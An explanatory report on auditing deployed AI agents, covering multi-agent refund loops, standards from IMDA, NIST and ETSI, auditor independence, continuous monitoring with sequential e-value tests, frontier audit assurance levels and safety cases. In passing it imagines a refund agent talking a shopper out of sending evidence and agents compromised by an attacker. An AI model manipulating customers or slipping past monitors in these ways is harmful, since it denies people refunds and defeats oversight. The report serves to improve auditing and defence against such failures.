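IMDA's framework addresses interaction between agents more explicitly than the other current documents. It recommends testing agents both individually and together, including what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one. It also recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, so that one agent is less likely to treat another's remark, such as "Customer is due £120," as an instruction.

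Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary. The framework is guidance, and few of its requirements are precise enough for an auditor to record a nonconformity. According to Computer Weekly, IMDA is developing separate guidelines for testing agents.

IMDA acknowledges that testing becomes harder when agents work across organisations, especially if a company can't inspect the other organisation's system. It advises companies to set out obligations in contracts, ask for logs of tool calls, and restrict the agent's job if the other party won't provide enough information. This advice is mainly about suppliers. The retailer can ask its model supplier for such terms because it pays for a service, but it doesn't buy the shoe manufacturer's agent and may have little influence over it.

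US standards work has concentrated on identity and security. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out plans for industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is about how a company should identify the agents within its own systems. Akto, a security vendor, reports that the planned demonstration will also cover agents inside one organisation. NIST is also planning sets of security controls for different kinds of AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the multi-agent set as a proposed use case in October 2026.

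Better identity records would at least help an auditor establish what happened. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation. An auditor could then tell from the retailer's log which version of the manufacturer's agent confirmed the fault on the boots, but not whether the confirmation should have led to a second refund. AIUC-1's requirement to log connections with other agents has the same limitation.

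### Grading how independent an audit is

Auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves, which creates another kind of interaction. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor should not simply count as independent or not. They propose three grades, each from 0 to 3:

- *Principal:* who controls the auditor, from the agent's own operators (0) to an outside party that appoints and pays the auditor (3).
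- *Substrate:* how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent, such as the model family, tools and guardrails.
- *Evidence:* who could have altered the records, from the agent's own account (0) and ordinary provider logs (1) to signed records with an outside witness (2) and records from hardware that proves which code produced them (3).

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor would therefore get 0 if it used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's account of itself.

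Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the problem using the example of a company that checks its procurement agent with a second agent from the same model family. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. Of every 100 faults that the first agent misses, the second misses 90 for the same reason and catches nearly all of the other ten. If the internal audit team reports 60% of what it catches, it reports only about six of the 100. In the same mathematical model, an outside firm that uses the agent's model family reports 8.9% of the hardest-to-detect faults, while an internal team with different technology and tamper-evident records reports 51.6%.

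Ghanem and Al-Bander make clear that they chose the values behind all these figures, so the figures can't show that buying different technology is six times as useful as hiring an outsider. But the warning is sound, and it also applies to the agents under audit. If the refund agent and the manufacturer's agent use the same model, both may fail to recognise a repeated claim, and an auditing agent built on that model might miss it too.

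Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a record can be genuine but incomplete, so each important record should include a statement of what it covers and leaves out. Their protocol doesn't deal with agents from two companies, but this rule suits that case well, because the retailer's log could be tamper-proof and still omit everything the manufacturer's agent did between messages.

### Who could audit both sides?

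The retailer's own auditor could find the loop, because the retailer holds every message that its agent sent or received, along with its refunds and the credits from the manufacturer. A search for orders with more than one refund would take minutes and need only the retailer's consent. But the auditor could not see the manufacturer's prompt or check whether the manufacturer's agent has the same problem with 50 other retailers.

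A joint audit would answer those questions. Both companies would have to agree on an auditor, a scope, and what happens if the auditor finds that one owes the other money. The auditor would need both companies' logs, with matching claim numbers and synchronized clocks, and records of each agent's version and every payment. Signed copies of each message would stop either company from changing its record of the exchange later. The companies would also have to protect shoppers' personal data and their own commercial secrets.

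The retailer and the manufacturer could write this into their contract, but a manufacturer that supplies 300 retailers won't want 300 joint audits. It could instead offer a test copy of its agent that any retailer's auditor could message without moving real money. The auditor could then try the refund loop without seeing how the manufacturer's agent works. This would be useful only if the test copy were the same version as the live agent, which a signed identity could help confirm.

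Consent is much harder to get when the suspected fault benefits both companies. Two shops whose pricing agents keep prices high have no reason to commission a joint audit, and sharing their pricing instructions could itself raise competition concerns. The natural auditor is then a competition authority with the legal power to demand records from both.

### Can limits replace prediction?

Auditors may not need to predict what two agents will do together if neither can do much damage. IMDA recommends enforcing limits through software outside the model and giving each agent only the tools it needs. It describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a cap on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any transfer above it.

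In assume-guarantee terms, such a limit is valuable because it holds whatever the other agent sends. Auditors can also test it fairly easily by trying to exceed it. But the limit has to apply to the right quantity. The refund agent's £200 limit applies to each refund, so it did not stop ten refunds of £120. If the software also capped total refunds on an order at its price, the loop would end after one refund.

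A daily limit is less precise. Suppose the retailer normally pays £15,000 in refunds a day and sets the limit at £40,000 to allow for the January rush. On an ordinary day, a loop could pay out another £25,000 before the software stopped it. A lower limit would reduce that loss but block legitimate refunds in January.

Limits set separately for two agents can also leave gaps. If the refund agent can't pay £300 without approval, it might ask the manufacturer's agent to pay the shopper directly, and neither company's software would necessarily treat that as a breach. To close such gaps, the companies would have to agree on a combined limit and who keeps the running total.

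Spending limits are still probably the best protection against this kind of loss, and cost much less than testing thousands of combinations. But they offer little protection against harm that doesn't involve overpaying. Suppose the refund agent tells a shopper with faulty boots to ask the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's agent sends them back to the retailer. Neither agent has spent any money or used a forbidden tool, but the shopper still has no refund.

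## Can auditing keep pace with a system that changes?

Most audit findings can go out of date when a system changes, although a hard limit, such as a cap on total refunds per order, keeps working when the refund agent's model changes. The main proposals are to retest on a schedule, reassess after a change or incident, monitor continuously, revise the specification more often, or make the company maintain a structured argument that its system is safe.

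### Retesting on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to repeat the tests more often, as happens every quarter under AIUC-1. In the earlier illustration with one invalidating change a year, moving from annual to quarterly audits raised the share of time for which a finding holds from 63% to 88%. Regular retests can also catch updates that the supplier never announced, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change first.

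More frequent audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that its lightest kind of audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so four a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. A refund agent would be much cheaper to test, but quarterly tests would still leave a new fault undetected for six or seven weeks on average. The retailer also knows the test dates and can postpone a risky update until testing ends.

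### Reassessment after a change or an incident

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards organisation, uses both planned and reactive triggers for assessments. Planned triggers include scheduled dates and system updates, and every new model triggers an assessment. Reactive triggers include a drop in performance, a security anomaly or a large shift in the data.

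Triggered audits put the effort where the risk is. An auditor needn't return to an agent that hasn't changed, and can test a new voucher tool in its first week. But a trigger works only if somebody detects the event, and an incident trigger usually comes after somebody has suffered harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies warn auditors of upcoming changes, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change should require recertification.

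### Continuous monitoring

Under ETSI's method, the company turns each requirement into a number, a threshold and a schedule, and software runs the checks. If a result breaches the threshold, the system's conformity status is adjusted or revoked. A certification body could read the results through a secure connection and maintain a "living certificate" that it renews or withdraws as evidence arrives.

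In one of ETSI's invented examples, an assistant summarises customer support tickets and must not reveal personal data. A scanner checks its outputs and logs every week and after each new release. The scanner detects personal data in 0.3% of entries, which is below the 0.5% limit, so the system passes. The company chose that limit because scanners raise false alarms. But the limit also allows some real leaks, and a name that the scanner doesn't recognise counts as clean.

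In the other example, a model forecasts demand for a shop's products, and the monitor measures how far current data has moved from the training data. It uses the population stability index, Σ (pₖ − qₖ) ln(pₖ / qₖ), where *qₖ* is the old share of cases of kind *k* and *pₖ* is the new share. Suppose 50% of the retailer's refund requests used to concern the wrong size, 40% a change of mind and 10% a fault, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.27, above the example's limit of 0.20. The index is a useful early warning because nobody has to judge individual decisions, but it doesn't measure whether the agent handles the extra fault claims badly.

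The company under audit defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measuring equipment. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices "where applicable". The retailer could therefore be monitored every hour against a lenient threshold that it helped set.

Suppliers can be part of the same system. The retailer's monitor could automatically read its model supplier's conformity status, which would partly solve the problem of unseen suppliers. But if that status lapsed, every business that relied on it might lose its own status the same day, long before it could switch models.

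### Auditing as monitoring for breaches

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a position paper from June 2026, argues that a pass or fail result hides too much uncertainty. It proposes treating each requirement as a constraint, estimating the risk that the live system is violating it, and intervening when that risk becomes too high. Developers would then use the results to update the model. The paper counts an audit as a success if the updated model passes, which gives developers a reason to train towards the audit's measures.

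The constraint still needs an exact definition. The paper cites COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending. When ProPublica found racial bias in its scores, the developer replied that they met a different definition of fairness. The refund agent could produce the same kind of dispute. Suppose it refuses 180 of 9,000 valid requests and 720 of 1,000 invalid ones. It refuses 2% of the valid requests, but 20% of its 900 refusals are wrong. The agent would pass a 5% limit on the first figure and fail a 5% limit on the second.

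### Why frequent tests cause false alarms

Suppose an auditor tests the agent every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agent complies. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore a real one.

The auditor could make each monthly test stricter by setting its false alarm rate to 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%, but each test then misses more real faults, and the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance. Pooling the data from every month doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps rechecking an ordinary test as data accumulates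 is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

### A running score for refund decisions

A sequential test allows the auditor to look after every decision. Suppose the specification allows at most 2% of refund decisions to be wrong. Each week, an independent reviewer rechecks 100 randomly chosen decisions. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each check:

- if the decision was wrong, multiply the score by 0.04/0.02, which doubles it;
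- if the decision was right, multiply the score by 0.96/0.98, which reduces it by about 2%.

These multipliers compare how likely each result is at a 4% error rate and at a 2% error rate. After *n* checks with *k* errors, the score is 2ᵏ × (0.96/0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The auditor raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

| Week | Decisions checked so far | Errors so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
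| 2 | 200 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 13 | 22 |

The threshold of 20 is 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the auditor will accept, here 5%. If exactly 2% of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, and with fewer errors it is below 1. If 1,000 compliant retailers each start with a score of 1 and stop if they reach 20, their expected average score can't exceed 1, so on average at most 50 of them reach 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the agent's whole life, however often the auditor checks.

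*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) calls a score of this kind an e-value, which is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. Multiplying two independent e-values gives another e-value, so the auditor could multiply the refund score by one from a separate set of test messages.

### How quickly would it catch a fault?

If the true error rate is 4% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 400 checks, or four weeks. It takes about 150 checks at 6% and around 4,000 at 3%. Between 2% and about 2.9%, the score tends to shrink even though the agent is breaking the 2% rule. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions that estimate the failure rate from earlier results instead of fixing it at the start, and these generally detected more faults.

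A good record causes another delay. If the reviewer finds 13 errors in 1,300 checks over the first three months, the score falls to about 0.00000002. If a model update then raises the error rate to 4%, the score takes about 2,600 more checks, or half a year, to reach 20.

Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the initial stake among tests that start on different dates. The retailer's auditor could start a new test each month for a year, give each one-twelfth of the stake, and add up the scores. The combined false alarm rate stays at or below 5%. A new test has to reach 240 to trigger an alarm by itself, because one-twelfth of 240 is 20, but at a 4% error rate that takes about 700 checks instead of 2,600. If the update raised the error rate to 20%, it would take about 50.

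At five minutes each, 100 checks a week take just over eight hours. With these checks, the retailer would catch a disastrous update within days, but would need about seven weeks to catch a doubling of the error rate. A large quarterly retest could catch the doubling just as quickly on average.

### Choosing which decisions to check

Random checks are inefficient at finding faults that affect only a few kinds of case. An auditor who suspects that the agent mishandles gift returns would rather check those first, but then the results no longer measure the agent's overall error rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether the system meets the standard in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. If it does, the auditor can choose any such group at any time without increasing the false alarm rate.

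Researchers tested an automated auditor on a language model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate its checks on the weak ones. In simulations, an auditor given the location of a fault could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 checks.

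Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully confirm that the auditor's search has failed until an agreed number of checks have been made, because the auditor might still find something on the next attempt. A pass also depends on how good the search was. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a planted fault.

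### Frontier AI auditing: what it covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines scheduled, triggered and continuous checks. It covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, and concentrates on those that keep their model weights private. It might cover the retailer's model supplier, but it would not cover the retailer, which only uses someone else's model.

Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. In the proposal's check against 300 recent incidents, this list covered all except those that didn't involve frontier AI and those that did no very significant harm. A few thousand wrongly refused refunds might well fall into the second group.

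The audit applies to the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. The proposal describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the main public model, while a riskier version runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter, tool or prompt after the test.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't.
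- The public service is secure, but thieves can reach the stored model weights.

### The four assurance levels

The proposal grades audits by how much a sceptical reader can rely on them. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly trusts what the company says. At the highest, the audit should withstand deliberate deception. The readiness dates below are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels rest on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon after.

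| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with some safety filters switched off; selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
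| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, training records and staff | Careless work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and internal safety discussions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
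| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors reproduce some of the company's tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that level 4, which borrows from arms control, could help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

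The levels would make reports easier to compare, and each comes with an explicit list of what it can't detect. But a level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The contributors also include people from AIUC, Apollo Research and METR, which assess AI systems and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

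### How its conclusions would lapse

Each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviewed it. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and use software to watch for changes in the live service.

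This would help with several of the faults described earlier. For example, a retailer would no longer rely on an 11-month-old report without knowing that the supplier had replaced the model. But certificates will lapse so often that buyers ignore them if the threshold for a material change is low, and small changes will add up unnoticed if it is high. The auditor also has to notice the change, and at level 1 much of the information about changes comes from the company.

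### Constant access and independence

An auditor who spends years inside a company learns things that a visitor would miss, but has more to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on it. At level 3, the paper therefore requires the auditor's funding to come from a source other than the audited company.

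Other professions consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A $3 million contract would make up at least 15% of the total for any firm with annual fees of $20 million or less. Because there are few frontier developers, the proposal suggests that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, which would weaken the protection. The proposal also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

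Familiarity is a risk even without a financial conflict of interest, because an auditor who talks to the engineers every week will probably end up advising them. A second team could recheck some of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment, but it would need much of the same access.

### Late and missing answers

To compute the running score, someone must judge whether each refund decision was right. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* notes that these judgments may arrive late or never. If the retailer learns of mistakes only through complaints, and customers take six weeks to complain, the score shows how the agent was performing six weeks ago.

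Customers who give up without complaining are a bigger problem. If 4% of decisions were wrong but only half of those led to a complaint, the monitor would record a 2% error rate, and a score based on that rate would not tend to rise. Rechecking randomly chosen closed cases avoids this and is worth the eight hours a week. But a reviewer can only judge what is in the file, so a refusal may look correct if the agent talked the shopper out of sending a photo of the broken sole.

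### Revising the specification at short intervals

More frequent testing against the same specification won't reveal that the specification omits something important. If it doesn't mention vouchers, the monitor may record a successful refund every time a customer who was owed cash gets a voucher. Once an auditor or customer identifies the problem, the scheme owner can add a requirement at the next revision, which under AIUC-1 is at most a few months away.

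Each revision gives companies and auditors more to prepare for and makes certificates harder to compare. ETSI acknowledges that changed requirements can alter the outcome of an assessment. Suppose an agent met 50 of 51 requirements in spring and 49 of 54 in autumn. It may have become worse, or the three new requirements may be hard to meet. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by reporting results for the old and new requirements separately. If the agent now meets 48 of the original 51 and one of the three new ones, both explanations are partly true.

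Two retailers with certificates from different quarters are harder to compare, because nobody has tested the one certified earlier against the new requirements. A scheme could keep a core of requirements unchanged for several years and revise the rest, but if buyers compared only the core, companies would probably put most of their effort into it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives it four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For the refund agent, part of one might look like this:

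- *Objective:* fraudsters can't obtain more than £40,000 in a day.
- *Argument:* software outside the model blocks any refund beyond that daily total, and the agent has no other way to pay.
- *Evidence:* failed attempts to exceed the total, and the permission settings on the payment tool.
- *Scope:* the current payment system and tools.

This helps after a change because it shows what each conclusion depends on. A new model doesn't affect this argument, but a new voucher tool does because vouchers could be another way to pay. An argument that the agent rarely refuses valid claims probably rests on tests of one model, so the retailer would have to repeat those tests after a model update.

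Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers there and in other dangerous industries are supposed to maintain the case from early design until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that people working on frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a model, and in effect argue that it is safe because the developer found no problem. They point out that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they don't crash in tests.

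The criticism is fair when applied to developers, but the retailer can't document how its supplier trained the model. The retailer could write a case for its own tools and limits, and would need the supplier's case for the rest.

The format is flexible, so a developer can use whichever methods suit its system, but this also makes two safety cases hard to compare. And because the company writes the argument, it may set out to confirm what it already believes. Feakins and colleagues call the danger "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic rubber stamp. An auditor would have to look for flaws in the argument as well as check the evidence, for example by asking whether the agent could persuade the shoe manufacturer's agent to pay instead.

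### Which remedy would catch which fault?

The table applies the remedies to faults that the refund agent might develop. It assumes that the continuous monitor is the weekly recheck of 100 decisions, and that reviewers judge only whether the agent should have approved the refund.

| Fault | Quarterly retest | Review after a reported change | Continuous monitor | Revised specification | Safety case |
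|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unannounced model update doubles the error rate to 4% | Probably, at the next test | No | Yes, in about seven weeks | No | No, but it shows what to retest afterwards |
| An unannounced update raises the error rate to 20% | Yes, at the next test | No | Yes, within days | No | As above |
| The agent gives vouchers to people who are owed cash | Only if testers search beyond the requirements | No | No | Yes, once somebody reports it | Perhaps, if a reviewer asks what customers receive |
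| The refund agent and the manufacturer's agent pay for the same boots repeatedly | Only if testers play the other agent | Perhaps, when the companies first connect the agents | Unlikely, if each approval looks valid by itself | Yes, after the first case | Perhaps, if it lists what each agent assumes |

For this retailer, the weekly recheck and a quarterly test with some open-ended searching look like the best value. Together they cover sudden failures and some omissions, and neither depends on the supplier announcing its updates. A short safety case for the payment limits would also be cheap. A living certificate adds little unless someone outside the retailer chooses the metrics.

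### Pilots in 2025 and 2026

Auditors have some practical experience with these methods but have rarely measured whether they find faults sooner. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried continuous auditing as a proof of concept on one system, which answers questions about medical images. Their study can't show how the method would work when a company has a commercial reason to choose easy metrics.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that early pilots of its lowest level had taken place by January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes plans for further pilots at AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits.

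*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The pilot used three scenarios, including a meal planner, and three levels of testing, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It tested an evaluation method, not continuous auditing. A direct test of continuous auditing would have to plant the same faults in similar systems, audit some annually and others continuously, and compare how long each approach took to find the faults.
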